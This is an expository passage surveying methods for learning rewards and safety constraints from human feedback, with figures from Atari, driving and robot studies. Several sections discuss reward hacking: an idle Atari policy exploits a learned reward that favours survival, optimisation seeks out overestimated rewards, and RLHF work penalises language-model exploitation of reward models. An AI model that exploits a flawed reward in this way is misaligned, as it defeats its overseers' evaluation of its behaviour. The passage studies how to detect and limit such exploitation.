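Suppose the answers leave three candidate rewards for the delivery robot. Under the first, which has probability 80%, the policy loses 1 unit compared with the best possible policy. Under the second (16%) it loses 5, and under the third (4%) it loses 60. The average loss is 4. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest loss L such that the policy loses L or less with probability at least 95%, which here is 5. The measure comes from finance, and Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance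 Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to policies with an unknown reward. Value-at-risk does not depend on the size of losses above it, so it would still be 5 if the third loss were 6,000 instead of 60. An alternative they mention, conditional value-at-risk, averages over the worst 5% and gives 49 in the original example.

Guarding against the worst reward imaginable can give absurd results. In a simulated motorway task, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. One avoided collisions but favoured the right lane, one changed lanes at random without regard to other cars, and one tried to hit them. The worst-case bound rated the safe policy as the most dangerous, because its use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration and one conceivable reward depends only on lanes. The value-at-risk bound gave little weight to such rewards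 and ranked the policies correctly, with losses of at most 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively.

### Sampling rewards from ranked games

A posterior over many weights seldom has a simple formula, so testers draw samples from it. Early Bayesian methods learned from demonstrations, and to judge each candidate reward they had to work out how an agent would best act under it. For an Atari game, that meant training an agent for more than ten hours per candidate. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses comparisons between recorded games instead. Its method, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), adds up the candidate reward along two recordings and checks whether the preferred one has the higher total. It generates 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

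Much of this speed comes from fixing most of the reward network in advance. The first stage trains a network to compress the game screen into 64 numbers, using both the rankings and tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen or estimating how far apart in time two screens are. The network is then left unchanged, and the reward is a weighted sum of its 64 outputs, the same linear form as in the short test, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. Each recording's output totals never change, so checking a candidate set of weights against 12 recordings takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

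The sampling procedure is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights. Each step changes the current weights slightly, rescales them to length 1, and computes how probable the rankings are under the new weights. If the rankings are more probable than under the current weights, the walk moves to the new weights. If they are half as probable, it moves with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left 9,750 samples.

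Each policy played 100 games, and each of its 64 feature totals was averaged across those games. Multiplying these averages by each sampled set of weights gives one predicted return per sample. The 5th percentile of these predictions is the lower bound, which the true return exceeds with 95% probability according to the posterior.

### The policy that did nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on five Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings of partly trained agents by actual game score, so the comparisons contained no human mistakes. The policies they tested included four checkpoints, A to D, saved as an agent improved, and a policy that never acted. Predicted returns have no natural unit, so the figures are comparable only within a game.

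| Game | Policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Checkpoint D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Checkpoint D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Enduro | Checkpoint D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 199.8 |
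| Enduro | Does nothing | 245.9 | −31.7 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Checkpoint D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598.2 |
| Space Invaders | Does nothing | 18.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Checkpoint D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The method's best result is on Beam Rider. The idle policy has the highest average prediction, so a tester who looked only at the average would have picked it. But it scores so badly under a few plausible rewards that its lower bound is far below that of every checkpoint.

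The lower bound also failed in Seaquest. The idle policy scored no points, yet its bound was 33 times that of checkpoint D. This may be because the idle policy survived for 99,994 steps, when the emulator timed out, while checkpoint D lasted about 2,265. The average prediction per step was between 0.022 and 0.025 for all five policies, including the idle one, so the learned reward in effect rewarded survival. Brown and colleagues had noticed that longer games tend to have higher scores, and that a small positive reward at every step would then fit the rankings. If none of the 12 recordings shows a long game with a poor score, the rankings can't be used to distinguish surviving from scoring well. Their prior may have made this worse by requiring the worst recording to have a total reward of at least zero.

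The same confusion occurred on a smaller scale in Space Invaders, which one of the authors played in several styles. Hiding behind a barrier scored nothing but had a lower bound of 39.0, while shooting only some of the aliens scored 315 and had a lower bound of 25.9. The player had survived longer when hiding. When the authors compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the order of the bounds reversed.

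They fixed the Seaquest result by adding one more recording to the ranking, a 3,000-step stretch of the idle policy. After they resampled the posterior, the idle policy's bound fell from 842.5 to −578.2, well below all four checkpoints. In Breakout, one bound had to be raised and another lowered. The policy trained on the learned reward was a false fail. It had the best score, 401, but a lower bound of −370.2, probably because no recording had scored above 32, which left the reward for such good play uncertain under the posterior. Ranking one game of this policy above the original 12 and one idle game below them raised its bound to 289.1 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5.

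The authors take this as an argument for keeping a human in the loop to watch what a policy does and rank it before anyone relies on the bound. Ranking one recording takes little effort. But they included the idle policy because they already suspected it would exploit the learned reward, and a tester facing an unfamiliar task may not know which policy to suspect.

### When a robot has seen enough

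Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar bound to decide when a robot can stop learning. Their data are demonstrations, in which a person shows which action to take in a given state, and not preferences. They measure the policy's loss as normalised regret:

regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

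All three values are expected returns under the same reward, for the best policy, the robot's policy and a policy that acts at random. A regret of 0 is the best possible, and 1 is no better than random. Multiplying the reward by ten or adding a constant to every return leaves the fraction unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of a learned reward no longer matters. A threshold of 0.3 means the robot may lose at most 30% of the difference in return between the best policy and a random one. This is easier to interpret than raw reward, but it can still mislead. If the reward counts only collisions, and a random delivery robot would hit 100 people a year while the best would hit none, a robot with a regret of 0.1 would hit ten people a year.

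After each demonstration, the robot samples rewards from the posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable reward. It then computes that policy's regret under every sampled reward. If an upper bound on the 95% value-at-risk is at or below the threshold, the robot reports that the demonstrations are sufficient. Otherwise it requests another demonstration.

The upper bound is needed because a finite set of samples only estimates the 95th percentile, and the estimate can be too low. Sorting the sampled regrets allows a correction that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Take 59 independent samples. Each has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, and the largest falls below it only if all 59 do. The probability of that is

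0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

so the largest of the 59 is at or above the 95th percentile with about 95% confidence. If the largest regret is 0.28, a robot with a threshold of 0.3 can stop. The general condition, which *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also uses, is N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − τ), where τ is the share of the distribution beyond the percentile and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 5% for both, N is 59. With 1,000 samples there is no need to use the largest, and the binomial distribution shows that the 39th largest is enough.

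One of the two 95% figures is a probability over what the human wants, and only more information from the human can improve it. The other measures how well the samples represent the posterior, and more computing can improve it. This second figure applies to a single check, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has several chances to stop because of an unlucky set of samples.

Samples from a random walk are not independent, which can badly weaken the second figure. If 59 samples contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the confidence falls from 95% to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In four of the five Atari games, Bayesian REX changed each of the 64 weights by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each step therefore moves the weights about 0.04 on a sphere of radius 1, and a random walk with steps of this size needs around 600 accepted moves to travel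 a distance of 1. Unless the posterior is very narrow, two samples taken 20 steps apart will be nearly identical. Long runs can compensate, but if the walk never reaches some plausible region, the samples won't show that it was missed. Starting several walks from different places helps to reveal this.

### Simulations and eleven users

The stopping rule did well in simulation. Trinh and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a driving task, a lunar landing game and a robot navigation task with lava to avoid, using regret thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. They compared it with two simpler rules, stopping when the policy no longer changed and stopping when it agreed with held-out demonstrations. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the rule's F1 score, which falls with both premature and missed stops, was near its maximum of 1 at every threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in these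 two tasks than the held-out check, although the two methods' F1 scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Stopping when the policy no longer changed used slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but made many more mistakes. Older theoretical guarantees would have required at least 64,963 demonstrations even for a regret of 0.5.

In the user study, 11 people taught a simulated robot in the gridworld and driving tasks, with a threshold of 0.3. The rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states and 25% of the driving states, while the simpler rules needed between 45% and 69%. On a five-point scale, participants gave the resulting policies average ratings of 4.31 and 4.15, compared with 3.00 to 4.00 for the others, but with so few people these differences were not significant. About 14% of the gridworld demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones were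 suboptimal. This was probably tolerable, because in simulation the rate of false stops stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Participants taught a reward that they were either given or chose themselves, expressed as weights on named features. The study therefore shows that the rule can work despite real people's mistakes, but it doesn't test the harder case, where people care about something the listed features can't express.

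### From demonstrations to preferences and costs

The same bound applies to a posterior built from preferences. The sorting step uses only sampled rewards and the policy's regret under each, so the tester can replace the demonstration likelihood with the Bradley-Terry likelihood without changing the other steps. In slides for a talk, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown names bounds for rewards learned from any type of human feedback as a research goal.

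Regret takes a lot of computation because V* requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward. This is easy in a gridworld but infeasible in Atari, so Bayesian REX bounds the return instead. Checking a constraint doesn't require V*. The tester samples cost functions from the posterior, computes the policy's expected cost C(π) under each, and compares the results with the threshold d. If the cost is linear in the features, one set of simulated trips is enough for all the samples. If the largest of 59 independently sampled costs is below d, the tester has 95% confidence that the policy satisfies the constraint under at least 95% of the posterior. As before, comparisons alone can't determine the threshold, so the data must also include labels of acceptable behaviour.

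### What the bound takes for granted

All of these probabilities are conditional on the prior, the features and the model of human choice. Brown and colleagues list good features, a well-mixed random walk and accurate preferences as assumptions behind their safety bounds. An error in any of these affects all the samples, so they can agree closely and still be wrong.

Of the three, the features seem the most worrying. Suppose the delivery robot's network compresses a street scene into 64 numbers, none of which distinguishes a person in a wheelchair from a parked bicycle. Every sampled reward then gives squeezing past either one the same score, and the bound will be tight even if people regard the two very differently. More comparisons won't widen it, because no setting of the 64 weights can express the difference. The features mattered a great deal in the Atari experiments. When Brown and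 colleagues trained them without the rankings, policies trained on the resulting rewards scored under 200 in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro, compared with more than 5,000 and at least 135 for the full method. They left detecting missing features to future work.

The prior matters most where the data don't distinguish between rewards. If it gives a reward zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. Even a uniform prior over the weights, as in the work on demonstrations, encodes an assumption, because changing the features changes which rewards are more probable. In Seaquest, the rankings didn't show whether staying alive was worth anything by itself, so the answer depended largely on the prior and the features.

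A wrong model of human choice can make the bound too optimistic even when the features are right. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound was highly accurate when the tester's model allowed for many mistakes. When the model instead assumed a very reliable demonstrator, the posterior fitted the mistakes as if they were intentional, and the bound often understated the true loss.

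People may also depart from the model in ways that extra randomness doesn't capture. Behavioural economists have found that people tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated such people choosing between robot actions among pedestrians. In the stronger version of this distortion, a 1% chance of the worst outcome counts like a chance of about 12%. A learner that assumed people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities mistook this attitude to risk for a difference in values. As the number of comparisons grew, its regret stayed higher than that of a learner that modelled the distortion, which kept improving. The experiment shows that a posterior can become narrower with more data while settling on the wrong reward. It doesn't show which model fits real people,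 because the simulated people followed exactly the model that the better learner used.

### How optimisation finds the errors

So far we have taken the policy as given, but in practice developers train it to score well on the learned reward, which changes how much the reward's errors matter. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked at random has an expected error of 0. The policy with the highest learned reward has an expected error of about 3.2, because it is the one whose quality the reward overstates most. With ten policies, the expected error of the top scorer is about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that for a broad class of errors the expected overstatement from this selection is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant offset,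 where v measures the spread of the errors and K is the number of candidates.

Reinforcement learning doesn't just pick from a fixed list, but adjusts the policy step by step towards whatever earns more learned reward, including states that the reward model overrates. These are often far from the training data, because people's answers have corrected the worst mistakes near it. For example, a submarine that sits still for 99,994 steps is far from anything in 12 ordinary games.

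If the prior, the features and the choice model were all correct, the bound would hold for any policy, however it was chosen, because the posterior already accounts for the data that guided the optimisation. The tester would only need to draw fresh posterior samples for the final check, since the policy may have been tuned to the old ones. But if the model is misspecified, optimisation favours policies whose reward is overestimated across the whole posterior.

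In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared two policies over 2,000 steps each, so game length played no part. The policy trained on the real game score earned 2,135 points and the one trained on the learned reward earned 649, but their lower bounds were in the opposite order, at 19.5 and 38.1. A third policy, a crude exploit that only dodged enemy fire, scored about 2 points and correctly received the lowest bound, 10.2.

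### Do newer uncertainty estimates help?

Much of the recent work concerns language models, where a reward model scores responses and developers train the language model to raise those scores. Like Bayesian REX, some of this work treats the reward model's last layer as uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a Gaussian posterior over that layer, which gives the probability that an error in the layer would reverse whether training encourages or discourages a response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the last layer's weights and the features as uncertain.

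The more common approach is to train an ensemble of a few reward models separately on similar data. Their disagreement serves as a proxy for the width of a posterior, and training can subtract a penalty where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. They also note that with five models the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and that the correction is only as informative as the posterior it is based on.

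These methods do catch some exploits. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that an optimiser quickly finds responses that fool some members of an ensemble but not all, which produces visible disagreement. Brown and colleagues had tried an ensemble of five on the Atari games, and in every game, including Seaquest, its bound for the idle policy was lower than its bound for any of the four checkpoints. But in Beam Rider it also rated the best checkpoint below the worst.

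Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as accurate models would give if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab use this observation to prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect a shared error that varies from response to response. Adding models also has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models removes 37.5% of the error variance and averaging a hundred removes 49.5%. The models' predictions can also converge during training, so *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which learns rewards for drone manoeuvres, resets ensemble members to prevent this.

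In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of five models overstated them less than using a single model did, and slightly improved the choices. But averaging still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had one among the candidates. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores did reliably better than averaging.

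Better posteriors are available. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods and argues that researchers adopted these methods without thorough comparison. It finds that the size and starting point of the reward model matter most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a method whose posterior predicts unseen answers better than an ensemble does, even with only five samples from each. But all the samples from such a posterior still share a choice model and a training set, so the proof about shared errors applies to them too. The newer methods reduce exploitation of a learned reward but don't eliminate it.

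Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the learned reward, such as an exact check of the answers or a person's judgement of the policy's own behaviour. Collecting this evidence can take a lot of work. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the remaining error that uses two independent measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. The extra recording in Seaquest took far less work because it targeted a known exploit. It corrected the assessment of the idle policy, but a policy trained on the corrected reward might exploit a different error, so people would have to check the new policy's behaviour too.

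## Asking people fewer questions

People judge behaviour far more slowly than a simulator produces it. A delivery company can simulate a million trips overnight, but a person who takes five seconds to judge each one would need 58 days without a break. Correcting a learned reward by having people rank extra recordings, as in the Atari experiments, also takes up their limited time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each answer.

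One way to ask fewer questions is to learn only the part of the constraint that affects the decision. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) give the example of a manufacturer who wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake and serve a batch to find out what customers think. The manufacturer only needs to test enough recipes to find the one with the fewest calories that customers accept.

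Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), chooses from a finite list of options, such as recipes or controllers for a car. Each option has k features, written x. The designer knows the reward θ · x but not the constraint value φ · x, because nobody has written down the weights φ. The goal is to solve

maximise θ · x subject to φ · x ≤ 0

with as few trials as possible. If the limit isn't zero, an extra feature that always equals 1 absorbs the difference, even when the limit is unknown. A trial of option x returns φ · x plus random noise. ACOL can try unacceptable options along the way, since the trials take place in a simulator, and only its final choice has to be acceptable. This freedom helps. In a small test problem, a variant that tried only options it had already shown to be acceptable needed many more trials.

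### Which options are still in the running?

ACOL works in rounds. After each round it estimates the weights φ from the results and calculates an interval for every option's constraint value:

φ̂ · x ± √β × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here φ̂ is the estimate, β sets the confidence level, and the matrix A adds up the features of the options in the trials. The second square root is small for options that resemble those in the trials, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. Suppose a delivery company has four controllers with the following intervals.

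| Controller | Trip time | Constraint value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 0.3 to 0.9 | Breaks the limit |
| B | 8 minutes | −0.2 to 0.4 | Could still be the best |
| C | 9 minutes | −0.5 to −0.1 | Acceptable |
| D | 11 minutes | −0.3 to 0.3 | Uncertain, but slower than C |

ACOL drops A, because its whole interval lies above zero. It also drops D, which may or may not be acceptable but can't beat C. Only B is left, so the next round aims only to narrow B's interval. If the doubt is about how much people mind close passes, trying a controller that passes people closely all the time may narrow it in fewer trials than trying B. ACOL calculates the mix of options to try that makes the widest remaining interval as narrow as possible. When no option is left in doubt, it stops and returns the acceptable option with the highest reward.

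The target width of the intervals halves each round, which takes about four times as many trials as the round before. If the option nearest the limit is 0.1 away from it, four rounds are enough, because the intervals are then at most 1/16 wide and none can contain zero. An option exactly on the limit could keep the algorithm running forever.

ACOL discards the results of earlier rounds because its narrow intervals are valid only if the choice of trials didn't depend on the results used to calculate them. Lindner and colleagues also tried a greedy version that keeps every result and picks one trial at a time. Its intervals have to be wider by a factor of roughly √k, and with these wider intervals it needed more trials than ACOL.

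### How close this is to the minimum

To work out the fewest trials that any method could need, Lindner and colleagues imagine two constraints that lead to different best options but produce nearly the same results. Any reliable method needs enough trials to tell them apart. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an accepted error probability δ, the number is at least

2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max (xᵀA⁻¹x) / (φ · x)²

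where A is now the average per trial, and the maximum covers options whose reward is at least that of the true best one. The denominator is the squared distance from the limit, so options near the limit dominate. In the hardest problems, where the options are all equally close to the limit and a trial of one gives no information about the others, the last factor equals k/C², with C the distance to the limit. For nine features, a 5% error probability and a distance of 0.1, the minimum is about 3,800 trials. Halving the distance raises it to about 15,000.

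ACOL matches this worst case up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better on the hardest problems. But G-Allocation, a simpler method that reduces uncertainty about all options evenly, matches it too. ACOL's advantage is on easier problems, where it can ignore most of the options. In one synthetic experiment, Lindner and colleagues added more and more features that didn't affect the best choice. G-Allocation and uniform sampling needed more trials as features were added, while ACOL's number stayed flat. ACOL still needs more trials than the minimum on some problems, because it has to test options that only someone who already knew the answer could rule out.

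### A simulated motorway

The main application is a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. The options are driving plans computed in advance. The reward is for holding a target speed, and the hidden constraint penalises behaviour including speeding, driving backwards and, most heavily, getting too close to the other car. The feedback is a simulated yes or no, and the probability of an unfavourable answer rises linearly from 0 at a constraint value of −1 to 1 at +1.

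ACOL found the right plan with fewer queries than G-Allocation, uniform sampling and the other methods with guarantees, but it still needed around 100,000, or about 140 hours of work at five seconds per answer. Many of these queries probably concern plans close to the limit. A plan that is 0.1 over the limit gets an unfavourable answer 55% of the time, and estimating that percentage to within five points takes about 380 answers. For a plan that is 0.01 over, the estimate must be within half a point, which takes about 38,000 answers.

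When Lindner and colleagues replaced the theoretical intervals with much narrower ones, the greedy version needed only about 1,000 queries. It still always found the right plan as long as the intervals were above a certain width, but they could see this only because they knew the right plan. An engineer working with real passengers would have to guess how narrow the intervals can safely be, so the hundredfold reduction in queries comes without a guarantee that the plan is right.

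The same preferences were also tested in new situations, both as a constraint and as a penalty subtracted from the reward. In one scenario, the car had to pull over to the right instead of keeping its speed. The penalty that had worked before was now too strong, and the car didn't complete the task. In another, three vehicles blocked the road, and the car with the penalty tried to squeeze between them to keep its speed. With the constraint, the car pulled over safely in the first scenario and stopped in the second, and the constraint needed no adjustment. Each scenario needed its own penalty strength, and even the smallest penalty that kept the car within the limit gave a lower reward than the constraint did. This comparison used the true constraint weights, whereas a learned constraint would carry its errors into the new scenario.

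### Choosing which two trips to compare

ACOL's feedback is richer than the comparisons in the earlier sections. Each trial returns a number on an absolute scale or, in the yes/no version, a judgment of whether that one option is acceptable. A choice between two trips gives only a noisy indication of which is better and doesn't show where the limit is. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that a comparison also reveals much less than a demonstration, which shows what a person would do at every step. It therefore matters which pairs people see.

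Volume removal is a popular rule for choosing which pair to ask about. After each answer, the Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the likelihood of that answer, so the total falls below 1 before rescaling. Volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected fall. This would be a sensible rule if people never made mistakes, because the fall would equal the share of candidates that the answer rules out.

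*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that volume removal has a flaw when answers are noisy. If somebody is shown two identical trips, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. The total falls by half, which is the largest expected fall possible, but the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same, so nobody learns anything from the answer. Volume removal works in practice only because search procedures tend to settle on other pairs before they find an identical one. Those pairs can still be very hard to judge. For example, the owner of a household robot that might move at any speed up to 10 metres per second could have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

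Bıyık and colleagues propose information gain instead:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights w. Identical trips score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the candidates predict that the person will certainly choose the first trip and half predict the second, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If each half instead gives its predicted choice a probability of 0.88, as in the crowding example in the first section, the score is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. The formula therefore gives higher scores to questions that people find easy without a separate measure of difficulty, though it relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict which questions those are.

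Choosing the best question one at a time is not quite optimal, because two questions that each look slightly worse may overlap less and reveal more together. Bıyık and colleagues prove that three times as many questions chosen this way yield at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence, provided the questions come from a finite list and sampling errors are negligible. They also propose that the robot stop asking when no remaining question would reveal enough to justify its burden, such as the person's time. This rule requires someone to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

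In simulations of four tasks, including driving and reaching among obstacles, systems learned the reward faster when they chose questions by information gain than by volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option improved volume removal, because questions comparing identical trips no longer scored best, but it was still slower than information gain.

### A floor and a ceiling on the number of answers

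A two-way answer has an entropy of at most 1, so no question can gain more than one bit. This puts a floor under the number of questions. Suppose a tester wants to know k weights, each between 0 and 1, to a precision of η. There are (1/η)^k combinations to tell apart, and N yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^N. So N has to be at least

k × log₂(1/η)

Learning ten weights to a precision of 0.01 takes at least 10 × 6.64, or roughly 66, answers. A precision of 0.001 adds only 33 more, whereas doubling the number of weights doubles the total. If people pick the better option with a probability of 0.88 at most, each answer carries no more than 0.47 bits and the minimum rises to about 141 answers. The same reasoning applies to labels of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, with the limit counted as one more weight. The six-question driving test is consistent with this minimum because it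 was distilled from 100 preference queries.

The minimum number of questions is lower if the tester only wants a decision. Picking one controller out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, however many weights the constraint has. This makes ACOL's approach attractive, but it also makes its 100,000 queries disappointing. Ten yes-or-no questions would be enough only if each one split the possibilities cleanly, and people's answers near the limit are close to random.

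Corrections are a related kind of feedback, and the number needed also has an upper limit. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person corrects a robot as it moves, using only a direction such as "down" or "left". The robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, and each plan has to respect a safety constraint with unknown weights. Like a comparison, a correction implies an inequality on those weights, which cuts away part of the region where the true weights could lie. The robot always uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Because every cut passes through this centre or removes it, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights.

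In an example with two weights, Xie and colleagues calculate that about 17 corrections are always enough, and simulated runs needed 12 on average. The guarantee weakens as weights are added. With ten weights, a correction might remove only a tenth of the region, and shrinking the region by the factor in the counting example could take about 440 corrections. The proof also assumes that people's corrections point in a safer direction on average and that the true weights lie in the initial region. If the true weights lie outside it, the estimates drift to its edge, so the user can tell that something is wrong.

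### When a neural network learns the constraint

The methods above depend on a short list of features. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), by Chirra and colleagues, instead trains a neural network to classify each combination of state and action as safe or unsafe. Evaluators mark a whole stretch of behaviour unsafe even if only one moment in it is unsafe, so the network has to learn to identify that moment.

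RLSF gives each moment the label of its whole stretch and treats the result as a classification problem with some wrong labels. This avoids the more obvious approach of multiplying the network's safety probabilities for all the moments in the stretch and comparing the product with the label, which makes training unstable over long stretches. Over 500 steps, the product is below 1% even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe. With enough data, RLSF's estimate for a moment approaches the fraction of its appearances that were in safe stretches, and the moment gets a cost of 1 if this fraction is below one half. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a courtyard on 30 safe trips and ten unsafe ones. The fraction is 75%, so the courtyard gets a cost of 0. A harmless gateway that leads to a crowded square might appear on five safe trips and 15 unsafe ones, so it would get a cost of 1.

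A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment of a trajectory, so the fraction of its appearances that fall in safe segments is zero. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The proof requires correct labels and requires every state to appear in the labelled data, which is harder to achieve when people are shown fewer trajectories.

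RLSF shows the evaluator a trajectory only if it contains enough new states. To identify these, it converts each state into a short binary code, using random projections that tend to give similar states the same code, and counts how often each code has appeared in the feedback so far. As the policy stabilizes, it visits fewer new states, so RLSF asks fewer questions without a preset schedule. In one comparison, novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries and learned better than random selection or selection by the network's uncertainty, both of which had a budget of 2,000. These results average only three runs per method.

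In each of 14 tasks, the evaluator saw between about 650 and 7,900 of roughly 10,000 trajectories. The number of labels varied far more. In a swimming task, one label covered a whole trajectory of 1,000 steps, so 650 trajectories needed 650 labels. In a task with small obstacles, the robot touched them so briefly that each step needed its own label, and 7,900 trajectories needed up to 7.9 million. A script supplied all the labels. A person could label whole stretches of video at once, but that would still be a lot of work.

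Reusing a learned cost can save more questions than choosing them carefully. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model on a simple point-shaped robot, leaving out readings about the robot's own body, and then used it without further feedback to train a four-legged robot on the same tasks. In the obstacle task, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3 against a limit of 40, about the same as when it trained on the true cost, though it earned somewhat less reward. More recently, Li and colleagues split training into two stages to reduce the labelling needed while the agent learns.

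*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses questions more directly, but asks for demonstrations instead of preferences. The learner picks a start and a goal, and a demonstrator takes the shortest safe path between them. Where the path bends around the forbidden region, it reveals part of the region's edge. The learner models the region with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It draws several plausible versions of the region, finds the most uncertain point on the edge of each, and places a start and goal so that the shortest safe path should touch that point. After each batch of demonstrations, it updates the model and repeats.

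For a simulated quadcopter, the resulting model correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. The quadcopter has 12 state variables, but its forbidden region is three-dimensional. Qiu and colleagues report that their method also did better for a robot arm with seven joints, where the region is seven-dimensional, but they give no accuracy figure because sampling such a space is difficult. A grid with 30 points along each axis has 27,000 points in three dimensions and about 22 billion in seven. Choosing demonstrations well may keep learning practical in that space, but somebody still has to find where the learned region is wrong.

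### Savings with real people

Most of these savings were measured using simulated answers. Lindner and colleagues generated their feedback from the true constraint, as did Chirra and colleagues, who acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy. Qiu and colleagues took their demonstrations from an optimiser that follows the shortest safe path, which few people do reliably.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour those questions produced. This shows that the same number of questions can produce a better result, but it doesn't measure how many questions a person could skip. *Learning Reward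 Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, but it uses the same tasks and 30-question design, so it adds little independent evidence. Both studies were about rewards, and neither asked people where acceptable behaviour ends.

Xie and colleagues come closest to showing that real people can teach a constraint with few answers. Fifteen participants taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm to reach through a slot. About 89% of attempts succeeded, with an average of about 16 corrections. On a real arm that had to pour water into a sink as it moved past, 84% of attempts succeeded, with an average of about seven. The averages leave out the failed attempts, some of which used more than 25 corrections. Wrong corrections were the main reason for failure, probably because a single one can permanently rule out the true constraint.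 The most impressive saving, 12 corrections where another method needed 240, came from simulated corrections, since the participants used only one method.

### The questions nobody asked

In the drone study, every target was higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge and people kept correcting it there. The constraint it learned matched the top edge and almost nothing else. Xie and colleagues note that the drone would fail with a target below the gate. The participants had no reason to notice this, because the drone flew safely to every target they saw.

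ACOL leaves similar gaps by design. In the example with four controllers, it did not determine whether controller D was acceptable, because D was too slow to matter. If the company later decided that battery life mattered more than speed, and D used the least power, the learned constraint would give an estimate for D, but its interval would still run from −0.3 to 0.3. Constraints may carry over to new tasks better than penalties do, but a method that stops once it can identify the best option for one task learns less that can carry over.

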